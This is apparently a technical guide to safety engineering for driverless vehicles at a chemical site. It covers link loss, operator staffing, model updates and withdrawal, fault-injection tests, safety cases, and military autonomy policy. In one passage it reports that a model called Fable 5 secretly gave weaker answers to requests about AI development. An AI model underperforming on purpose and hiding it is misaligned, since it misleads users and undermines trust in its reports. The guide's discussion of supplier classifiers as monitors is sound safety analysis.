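The queue calculation supports Cummings and Koopman on fleet size. A growing company can employ fewer operators per vehicle without customers noticing on a normal day, so it has little commercial reason to keep enough for a disturbance. But a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles would be a poor rule, because two operators are plenty for the site's 40 vehicles if each needs help every two hours and far too few if each needs it every 10 minutes. A regulator could instead specify an event, such as a blackout across a third of the city, and ask how many vehicles would stand in a traffic lane for more than two minutes.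 The CPUC already counts stops of that length.

China may put the requirement on the vehicle. According to 凤凰网's July article, a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026 would require the automation to carry out a reasonable strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Smith proposes something similar through the definitions, by setting a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve the label Level 4. Such rules would apply both when links are lost and when staff are overloaded. But they can't fully replace staffing rules, because somebody still has to move the cars that have pulled over.

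### The plan for the site vehicles

The designer keeps two operators and plans for the disturbance separately. An alarm sounds when the fleet makes eight requests within five minutes. On a normal day, chance alone produces that many requests in about one five-minute period in 3,000, but in the steam the fleet makes eight requests in just over two minutes.

The alarm sends 28 vehicles to the nearest marked stopping places. These are at most 100 metres apart, so at 2 metres per second the drive takes less than a minute. If each vehicle requests help once every 10 minutes on average, about two of the 28 will need it on the way. The operators help those first, starting with any vehicle that blocks the fire crew's route or has several others behind it.

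A vehicle that has waited five minutes drives back to its last stopping place if its detector reports the way clear, and otherwise stays where it is. But a vehicle on the stretch beside the trench always waits, because its automation can't drive it out.

The fire crew gets a telephone line that bypasses the operators' queue. The shift manager answers it and has a map of every stopped vehicle and the authority to halt the whole fleet.

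## Deciding who can update, stop or withdraw the model

The shift manager at the chemical site can halt the whole fleet, but the companies that supply its AI models may also be able to stop or change it. How much they can do depends largely on where each model runs.

### How placement divides authority

A company that runs a model in its own data centre controls the only copy its customers use. If it finds a fault, it can correct or withdraw the model for all of them within minutes. An update that introduces a fault reaches everyone just as fast, and a customer who has tested the old version can't go back to it unless the company still offers it.

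A model stored on the vehicle stays the same until somebody installs another. The site can keep running the version it has tested, even after the supplier has found a dangerous fault in it.

The supplier may still control a model when its file is on the vehicle. Some software stops working unless it regularly contacts the supplier's licence server, and some installs updates by itself. The designer can check for both by cutting a vehicle off from the supplier for longer than the licence period, restarting it and confirming that the same version still runs. The models on the site server need the same test.

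If a model keeps learning while in use, its behaviour changes without anyone deciding to change it. Adelard points out that an assessor would have to show that every possible change is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. The site vehicles therefore use models that don't learn in operation, so somebody can approve or refuse every change.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, customers of the US company Anthropic lost access to a cloud model three days after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department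 had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

*Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that by 9:59 p.m. requests to either model returned an error directing users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. Fable 5 returned after almost three weeks with a lower usage limit for subscribers, according to the Russian news site Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026).

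Customers are known to have lost access to two models, while Anthropic's others kept working. None of these accounts describes an injury or a safety-critical system that depended on Fable 5, and probably few such systems had adopted it within three days.

The case is still useful for planning, because customers could not have prevented the withdrawal. A 19-day absence is 456 hours, nearly nine times the 52.5 hours of annual cloud downtime the designer assumed for the site. The operator's nationality could matter too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish the nationality of AI users.

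Switching to the suggested replacement would have restored service, but the customer might never have tested that model for the task. A designer who wants an automatic switch has to test both models beforehand.

A supplier can also change a model's answers without withdrawing it. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as work on developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. aicentral reports that after developers complained, Anthropic apologised and promised to make such cases visible, but kept the restriction. The daily test pictures would not reveal a restriction that applied only to other kinds of request. The contract should require the supplier to identify, with every answer, the model and version that produced it and any restriction that affected it.

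### What the operator has to settle

For each model, the operator needs to know who may change it, how much notice and retesting a change requires, and what runs if the model is withdrawn.

More people should be able to restrict the vehicles than to change their software. An operator may immediately lower the speed limit or send vehicles to their marked stopping places. The site's safety engineer and a second person must both approve installing a model or raising the limit again. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may tell the site to stop using the model, but must not be able to switch it off while a vehicle is moving, since the vehicle might then stop beside a chemical leak.

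The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains a useful scale for retesting autonomous weapons. Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, which may need their own tests. A change to the *state transition matrix*, which describes how the system can move between states, may require retesting the whole system.

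The site's handover table serves the same purpose as that matrix. If a retrained detector recognises more kinds of protective suit, the table stays the same and the designer repeats the detection tests. If an update lets vehicles drive past the trench by themselves, it adds a handover, so the designer must also reconsider the fallbacks.

After these tests, an update to the on-board detector goes to two vehicles first. Suppose the update has a fault that appears on average once in 100 hours of driving. Over 15 ten-hour days, the two vehicles drive 300 hours in total, so the chance that the fault appears is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours has only a 3% chance of appearing in the same trial, so the trial can't replace the earlier tests.

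The trial also leaves 38 vehicles on the old version for 15 days. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, the site has to slow or park those vehicles in the meantime.

| Model | Who may change it | Notice and retesting | What runs if it is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board detector | Safety engineer and a second person | Picture tests and staged encounters, then two vehicles for 15 days | The previous tested version, if it lacks the fault; otherwise the vehicles park |
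| Detector on the site server | The same two people | Picture tests, including a count of false alarms | The on-board detector alone |
| Detour suggestions on the site server | The same two people | Comparison with operators' past decisions | Operators choose the detours |
| Route planning in the cloud | Supplier | 30 days' notice; site staff check sample plans | The last approved plan, which staff adjust by hand |

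The entries in the last column have to work without the 30 days' notice, because a contract with the supplier can't bind a government. If no sound version of the on-board detector exists, parking is the only safe choice for the whole fleet, because two operators can't drive 40 vehicles remotely.

### Lost communications in US weapons policy

Weapons designers can also use placement to preserve human control. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon had barely changed since the 2012 edition.

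The rule on lost links did change. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles or aircraft would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 edition, which replaced it, omits the sentence containing this requirement.

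More general requirements in the 2023 edition partly address the same situation. A drone that chose its own targets whenever its link failed would be an autonomous weapon in that mode. Unless it qualified for an exception, such as the one for certain defences against incoming attacks, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before the military fielded it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

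A weapon that can't stay within the intended time and area must also end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. But on a plain reading, an autonomous weapon that stays within those limits may continue after the link fails, even though nobody can then call it off.

The directive may have changed again. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September. News outlets don't appear to have reported a new edition by early October, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and it became known only in June, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A weapons designer should therefore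 ask the department which edition applies.

### Cloud-only deployment as a safeguard

OpenAI relies partly on where its models run to keep them out of autonomous weapons. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract for classified work with the Department of Defense, which has also used the name "Department of War" since 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices.

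OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. Cloud deployment also lets the company run and update its own *classifiers*, programs that scan for forbidden uses, so it can independently check whether the department is keeping to the agreed limits.

Such a weapon probably does not need an on-board model, because the directive's definition depends on whether an operator intervenes, not on where the computer is. A cloud model could pick a target from a drone's video and send back its position, and a simple autopilot could fly the drone there. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,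 also sees the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

Network delay would not rule out such a weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 robot system, for example, responded through the cloud in about 250 milliseconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, which hardly matters if its target is a parked vehicle whose position it already has.

OpenAI can reply that placement is only one of its safeguards. It also has classifiers, security-cleared engineers and safety researchers, and the right to end the contract if the department breaks the terms. These could stop some uses that cloud placement alone would allow. For example, a classifier might detect a rapid stream of requests for target positions. But a question about which vehicle in a picture is a missile launcher looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a drone. To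 tell the difference, OpenAI's staff would have to know what the department has connected to the model.

The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is also narrow. It bars the department from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to select its own targets once a commander has activated it. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a later, looser directive would not weaken it. But the 2023 edition already lacks a human-in-the-loop requirement, and tying the contract to that edition does not add one.

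Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's models out of any weapon that must continue choosing targets after losing its connection. For connected weapons, it gives the supplier a chance to detect and refuse a forbidden use, but how much this helps depends on how much of the model's use the supplier can see.

### Who may switch off a military model

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Mondaq's legal summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, adds that agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

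The concern behind this rule is reasonable, because soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew a model during an operation. But if a supplier needs its customer's approval to tighten a classifier, the classifier is no longer an independent check on that customer. In a statement published three months before the memorandum, OpenAI said it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. That claim is hard to reconcile with the memorandum unless the government approves changes in advance or doesn't count the classifiers as part of the system.

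A contract could reduce the conflict by treating new work differently from work in progress, as the chemical site does when it forbids suppliers to switch off a moving vehicle. The supplier could refuse new kinds of task immediately but would have to give notice before withdrawing a model from an operation already under way. The two sides would still have to agree on what happens when an operation in progress breaks the terms.

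### Jamming

An enemy can jam a weapon's link by broadcasting noise on the frequencies the link uses. Directive 3000.09 lists jamming among the causes of failure, and weapons have to work against opponents who take countermeasures. If a drone depends on a cloud model or a remote operator and returns home whenever it loses the link, a jammer can defeat it without shooting it down. Designers therefore have a strong reason to put target selection on board.

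OpenAI's cloud-only terms can't prevent the military from building autonomous weapons with other models. Under NSPM-11, agencies may customise AI or develop their own where a commercial product doesn't suit the mission, and a detector that recognises vehicles can be far smaller than a general language model.

Planners appear to be at least considering such weapons. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine passage concerns the future.

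A designer can still build a drone that resists some jamming without letting it choose targets, by following the lost-communications rule from 2012. An operator selects a target while the link works, and a model on board follows that target if the link fails. If the drone loses sight of the target, it breaks off the attack. The on-board model might still confuse the chosen vehicle with a similar one nearby, so testers should cut the link, hide the chosen vehicle and show the drone a similar one.

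## Making and testing the safety case

A test that cuts a machine's network link shows how that machine behaved on one occasion. Before 40 driverless vehicles start work among people, the designer also has to convince an assessor that the tests were the right ones and that the results are good enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

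*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle stops within 0.7 metres when the link fails". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a record of brake tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The argument is the part of a safety case that developers most easily leave out. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard demands without learning why those documents make the system safe. This becomes a problem when the standard's assumptions no longer hold, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple.

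### Three ways to justify an AI component

Adelard expects a safety case to be mostly about the system around the AI, so it proposes three possible claims about that system: the system can tolerate the AI's failure, other parts prevent the hazard, or the remaining risk is justified because the AI reduces a greater one. Different hazards will usually need different claims. In each case, UK nuclear regulation also expects the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning the designer has taken every further precaution worth its cost and effort.

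| Claim | Where the AI can run | Control states | Example at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system tolerates the failure | Anywhere, if the limits on its output are on the vehicle | Any state in which every possible output is safe, including no output | Tomorrow's route plan from the cloud |
| Other parts prevent the hazard | Anywhere, if those parts work without the AI and the link | Driving alone, with an automatic guard; remote assistance, with an operator who has time | Laser scanner that backs up the on-board detector |
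| The AI reduces a greater risk | Anywhere, if the benefit outweighs the harm from outages | Mainly driving alone, because nobody sits in the cab | No drivers near chemical leaks |

A designer can claim tolerance when the system stays safe whatever the AI outputs, without anyone checking whether the output is correct. Adelard's examples include capping a number and using a valve that physically cannot open too far. This claim suits cloud models because a late, missing or changed answer is another output the system has to tolerate. For example, a bad route plan wastes time, but the vehicles still brake for obstacles.

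This claim is harder to make for an AI that gives advice. Adelard warns that an AI used only for diagnostics can still affect safety if an operator draws the wrong conclusion from its output. Detour suggestions can affect safety in the same way, so the designer has to rely on the operator to catch the bad ones.

The large detector on the site server can only add stops, but a van following too closely could hit the vehicle during a needless stop. The designer can claim that the system tolerates the detector's errors only if other traffic keeps its distance, or if the vehicle brakes more gently when only the server has requested the stop.

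Limiting an AI's output is not enough to justify using it because, as Adelard observes, a random number generator inside the same limits would be just as safe. The designer still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative.

If other parts of the system are meant to prevent the hazard, they must keep working when the AI fails. A remote operator can reject a bad detour proposed by a cloud model, but cannot help when the vehicle has lost its connection to both the operator and the model. The safeguard against fast hazards must therefore be on the vehicle, wherever the AI runs.

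The trade-off claim requires a comparison with doing the work without AI. Suppose that with human drivers the site would have 0.8 serious injuries a year, 0.5 to drivers from chemical leaks and 0.3 to pedestrians. Driverless vehicles eliminate the driver injuries. If they injure twice as many pedestrians, and workers who recover stopped vehicles suffer 0.1 injuries a year, the total is 0.7. The site as a whole is slightly safer, but the risk to pedestrians has doubled. That risk also isn't as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if a cheap barrier would protect them.

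People may reject such a trade even when the total falls much further. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country had about 3,200 road deaths a year. Where the model runs also affects the comparison. A cloud outage can strand 40 vehicles at once, and every worker who goes out to a stranded vehicle faces some risk.

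### The case for losing the link

The next step is to write the part of the case that deals with a lost link. In line with the rule that Brettin and colleagues propose for remote operation, it rests on the vehicle's ability to stop, not on the reliability of the network. The designer's main claim is: *if a moving site vehicle loses its link, it comes to rest without unreasonable risk to anyone.*

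The argument is that this holds in every control state in which the vehicle moves: driving alone, remote assistance, remote driving and local control. The argument works only if the list is complete and the designer has dealt with each state. The earlier table of fallbacks has no row for remote assistance, so the designer still has to deal with that state. A vehicle might lose its link halfway along a path that an operator approved from a picture taken a minute earlier. The designer decides that the vehicle should then stop at once, and that operators may approve only paths on which such a stop is acceptable.

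The table below covers remote driving beside the trench.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assessor's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the loss within 0.5 seconds | A timer in a conventional controller measures the time since the last command | Code review; link cuts | The picture may freeze while commands still arrive |
| It stops within 0.7 metres of its last command | A limiter keeps it to 1 metre per second | Brake tests with a full load on a wet road | The limiter relies on a map, and the trench may have grown |
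| Nothing hits it from behind | Operators admit one vehicle at a time | Entry records | Contractors' vans don't ask the operators |
| It can stand there safely | The stretch is away from the tanks, and a worker can reach it | Site survey; drills | A leak may start after it stops |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call such doubts *defeaters*. A defeater is a claim that can target any part of the argument. Before the case is complete, the designer has to refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. The refuted ones stay on record so a later assessor can see that somebody has considered them.

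Because of the doubt about the frozen picture, the operator's desk is now designed to stop sending commands when its newest picture is more than half a second old. The vehicle's timer runs out half a second later. The vehicle travels about 1 metre in that full second and another 0.2 metres while it brakes. The designer therefore has to change the claim for this failure from 0.7 to 1.2 metres and check that there is enough room.

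A barrier that opens only for the site's own vehicles would keep vans out. Comparing the map with the trench every day would address the problem with the speed limiter. But nobody can rule out a leak that starts after a vehicle has stopped, so the site manager has to decide whether to accept that risk, given how long a worker needs to reach the vehicle.

Some doubts are about what one company assumes about another's product. Adler and Klaes suggest that each supplier should state what it guarantees about its component and under which assumptions, so that the manufacturer can check whether the rest of the system meets those assumptions. In their example, an infrared camera can detect a worker only if the worker's clothes let enough heat through, so the site may have to restrict what people wear. The site's detector needs a similar statement about protective suits.

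Moving the model between the vehicle and a server changes these assumptions. A supplier might guarantee detection only if each picture is less than 150 milliseconds old. If the model runs on the vehicle, the designer has to show that the processor doesn't overheat and fall behind. If it runs on a server, the designer also has to show that the network delivers the pictures in time.

### Causing the faults on purpose

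*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. The site's tests use an empty road, dummies instead of people and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the parts under test.

| Fault | How to cause it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Switch off the radio during remote driving, then block only one direction | The vehicle stops within the claimed distance and stays there when the link returns |
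| Late link | Hold back every message for 3 seconds, then release a backlog at once | The vehicle rejects the old commands and stops |
| Frozen model | Make the detector repeat "road clear" while a dummy stands ahead | The laser scanner stops the vehicle before it reaches the dummy |
| Overloaded operators | Send simulated requests at the rate expected in steam, then 40 at once | The alarm sounds and the vehicles park without blocking the fire route |
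| Unannounced handover | Call an operator without warning, leave a desk empty, or have both operators answer | The call reaches somebody, and only one person gets control |

Blocking only one direction matters because switching off the radio stops both pictures and commands, whereas a real fault can affect only one. A constant delay is a harder test than a cut because late commands that arrive at regular intervals keep resetting the timer, so the vehicle has to check each command's age against its own clock. If that clock is wrong by a second, the vehicle could accept old commands or reject good ones, so the tester should shift the clock too.

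In the frozen-model test, the false answers need up-to-date timestamps. Otherwise the vehicle may stop because the answers look old, and the test won't show whether the scanner works. The tester should repeat the test with a dummy lying on the ground, since the scanner's beam may pass over it.

The overload test should run while the real vehicles are parked, because operators who are busy with simulated requests might miss a real one. It should also include telephone calls from the fire crew and the site manager, so that it measures how fast operators answer requests when they are interrupted.

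Testers should choose when each fault occurs based on the purpose of the test. To find weaknesses, they should choose the worst moments, such as when the vehicle enters a bend with a full load. To estimate how often the vehicle would fail in service, they need moments that represent normal operation.

### How much a clean series of tests proves

Suppose testers cut the link 300 times and the vehicle stops correctly every time. If the true probability of failure per cut is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the designer sets this equal to 5%:

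(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 cuts without a failure, the bound is 3/300, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in a thousand. If the rate were 1% or higher, 300 cuts in a row without a failure would occur at most about one time in 20.

In the next table, we assume that the fleet loses its link 100 times a year while an operator is driving, and that each test takes 2 minutes.

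| Clean cuts | Failure rate below | Failed stops could be as frequent as | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 a year | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 1 a year | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 years | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 years | 1,000 hours |

If the system fails in one of 300 cuts, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the designer then fixes the fault, the count restarts at zero because the earlier successes came from a different version.

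The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real operation. If the testers spread the 300 cuts over six conditions, such as wet roads and full loads, they have only 50 for each, enough to support a claim of "below 6%" for that condition. Testing 300 cuts on one new vehicle also provides little evidence about 39 others with worn brakes.

Each such bound can also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want those who write a safety case to state both how safe the system is and how confident they are in that claim. They take 95% confidence to mean expecting to be wrong one time in 20. If a case depends on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, and the possible errors are independent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%.

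Understanding the design can reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers know nothing else about a system that has run for n hours without failure, it has about an even chance of running for another n. If they are already 95% confident from conventional assurance that it has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby consider another 10n hours likely. A company can also start small and count its first year in service as evidence for the next. If the site began with five vehicles working 4,000 hours each, the company would need confidence in 20,000 vehicle-hours of operation, and about 2,000 hours of testing without failure might be enough.

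This shortcut works for the timer and the brakes because engineers can examine how they work. It may not be available for an AI model, which nobody understands well enough to be 95% confident beforehand. The designer therefore has a good reason to use conventional parts to handle a lost link.

Adelard describes other limits on testing AI. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, because the program behaves predictably between them. A trained model can fail far from any boundary, so a detector that finds a worker at 5 metres and at 12 might still miss the same worker at 9. Developers also often split one collection of pictures into training and test sets, so any gap in the collection affects both. If the collection has no pictures of the new protective suits, the detector can pass every test and still miss people wearing them.

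### What to repeat after an update

Test results for an AI model apply only to the version tested. When engineers fix a bug in conventional software, they can usually show that the change did not affect other parts of the program. According to Adelard, changing an AI model's training data or process can alter its behaviour in unrelated situations, and even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. Adelard expects most such changes to require complete revalidation.

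How much of the rest of the case survives depends on how well the designer has separated the AI from the other parts.

| Change | Repeat | Can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on-board detector | Picture tests, staged encounters, timing in hot conditions, link cuts while driving alone | Link cuts during remote driving, if the timer and brakes are unchanged |
| New camera or new road lighting | The same tests, although the model is unchanged | Brake tests |
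| New wireless network | Link cuts and delays, age of pictures at the server | Picture tests on stored images |
| New control state or handover | Hazard analysis, handover tests, operator drills | Tests of parts that the change cannot affect |
| New route planner in the cloud | Checks on sample plans | The rest of the case, if it tolerates any plan |

Tests that cut the link while the vehicle is driving itself need to be repeated after the detector is retrained, because the vehicle uses the detector to reach the next stopping place. If the link is cut during remote driving, a timer applies the brakes regardless of the detector's output, so retraining does not change that response.

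Retesting also limits how often the model can change. To claim that the detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a worker, the designer needs 3,000 encounters without a failure. At 5 minutes each, they take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one team. If the supplier retrained the model every month, the team could not finish testing one version before the next arrived. Adelard advises developers to consider this during design, since a safety case for some systems may be feasible only if those systems rarely change.

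Lee and colleagues note that an operator using a cloud model may be unable to freeze the version it assessed. If so, the safety case can't rely on test results for the model. The designer must instead argue that the system tolerates any answer the model gives or that a guard on the vehicle prevents the hazard.

### What authorities ask for

Most authorities require a fallback or human oversight but leave much of the design to the developer.

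| Source | Where it is specific | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's remote-driving regulation | Approved operating area; a system for a minimal risk manoeuvre that is separate from automatic emergency braking | What the manoeuvre has to achieve |
| UK Law Commission's advice | The safety case should cover connection loss; a stopped vehicle may be hit from behind | Showing that the response is safe enough |
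| BSI Flex 1886 (UK) | Enough on-board automation for a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails | How to carry out the manoeuvre |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | People can override or stop a high-risk system; it is accurate and robust | Time limits, error rates and the type of fallback |
| Civil aviation rules | No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure | How to design the system so that this holds |

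The German regulation covers vehicles that people drive entirely by remote control. Brettin and colleagues report that it defines the permitted operating area mainly by geography, but also by network coverage, weather, time and traffic. They note in their braking study that the regulation doesn't specify what the minimal risk manoeuvre must be able to do. A developer might therefore propose an immediate stop in lane, which caused many collisions in the study's simulations.

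The UK Law Commission identified that danger and recommends that operators of remotely driven vehicles address connection loss in their safety case, but it sets no maximum deceleration or minimum distance to the traffic behind. According to Brettin and colleagues, BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, warns that a vehicle that simply brakes to a halt straight ahead will often not be making a low-risk manoeuvre, but concedes that better solutions still need research.

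The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding an output or halting the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. The site operators' button could help satisfy this requirement but still come too late for a worker 12 metres ahead. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

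Aviation rules contain some of the most specific requirements, including the rule about single faults and the strict limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US regulator certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or propeller. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software to push the nose down. The developers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single failed sensor. The rule about single faults didn't prevent the crashes because applying it depends on someone first recognising the danger.

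Another problem with more detailed rules is that they may not make AI reliable enough. Many industrial standards assign each safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) and prescribe development measures for each level. At SIL 4, the strictest, a function may fail in at most one in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that trained models misclassify between one in 10 and one in 1,000 inputs in common tasks. The comparison is rough, because a vehicle takes many pictures of the same person, and the standards apply the numerical targets only to random hardware faults. But the gap is so wide that Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables of measures for AI could achieve the reliability the levels require. They prefer an individual safety case for each system, in which the developer has to argue that the chosen measures are sufficient.

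That flexibility suits new technology, but it lets developers judge their own assumptions. An authority could keep the flexibility and still prescribe the test for connection loss. It might require every remotely driven vehicle to be tested by cutting its link at full speed with another vehicle close behind, and let the developer choose how to prevent a collision.

### Trusting the AI or guarding it

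Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways AI assurance can go wrong: it can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. They wrote mainly about large general-purpose models, but their warnings come from decades of work on aircraft and other critical systems.

A common mistake is to draw the system boundary too narrowly. If the site's case covers only the detector, it omits the operators, the contractors' vans and the way updates reach the vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers around the world in 2024. A bad update could likewise stop all 40 vehicles, even if the detector is excellent.

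They also warn that developers test AI mostly from the outside, for example with random inputs or by trying to provoke failures, and that this gives very low confidence. More of the same testing won't make an everyday system suitable for critical use, because critical systems need different methods of development and justification. Developers also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a *counter-case*, which argues for the opposite claim. At the site, a second team could try to show that the vehicles are unsafe and receive credit for every weakness it finds.

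Caution is still needed when the two components are different, because they can fail together. Suppose the on-board detector misses one worker in 100 and the laser scanner misses one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, only one worker in 100,000 would be missed by both. But if a tenth of the workers whom the detector misses are crouching below the scanner's beam, one worker in 1,000 is missed by both.

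Bloomfield and Rushby, like Adelard, prefer to rely on safeguards around the AI. They call this the *dependability* perspective and contrast it with the *trustworthiness* perspective, which relies on confidence in the AI itself. A safeguard can be much simpler than the system it protects. A reactor's protection system, for instance, needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

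This approach is weaker when the guard has to understand its surroundings. A guard that checks an AI's planned movements against the AI's own picture of the road can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from that picture. Simple emergency braking uses its own sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They therefore propose several layers, in which a safety-focused AI would intervene first and a simple conventional guard would be the last resort. The conventional guard would then make fewer abrupt stops, although nobody could say how many fewer.

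Safeguards are the better foundation for the site vehicles' safety case, because the designer can measure what the scanner detects and how far the vehicle travels before it stops. But at 5 metres per second the vehicle needs 6 metres to stop after the scanner detects an obstacle, so it can't stop in time if a worker steps out from behind a tank 3 metres ahead. The AI detector might recognise the danger earlier, but the designer can't prove it would do so reliably.

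The designer can instead change the site. Under EN ISO 12100, a machinery standard that Adler and Klaes describe, designers first design the hazard out, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. Railings along the roads would keep workers from stepping out except at marked crossings, where the vehicles would slow to 2 metres per second. At that speed the scanner can stop a vehicle in 1.2 metres without the AI. But railings could also trap someone running from a chemical leak, so the designer has to add gates and repeat the hazard analysis.
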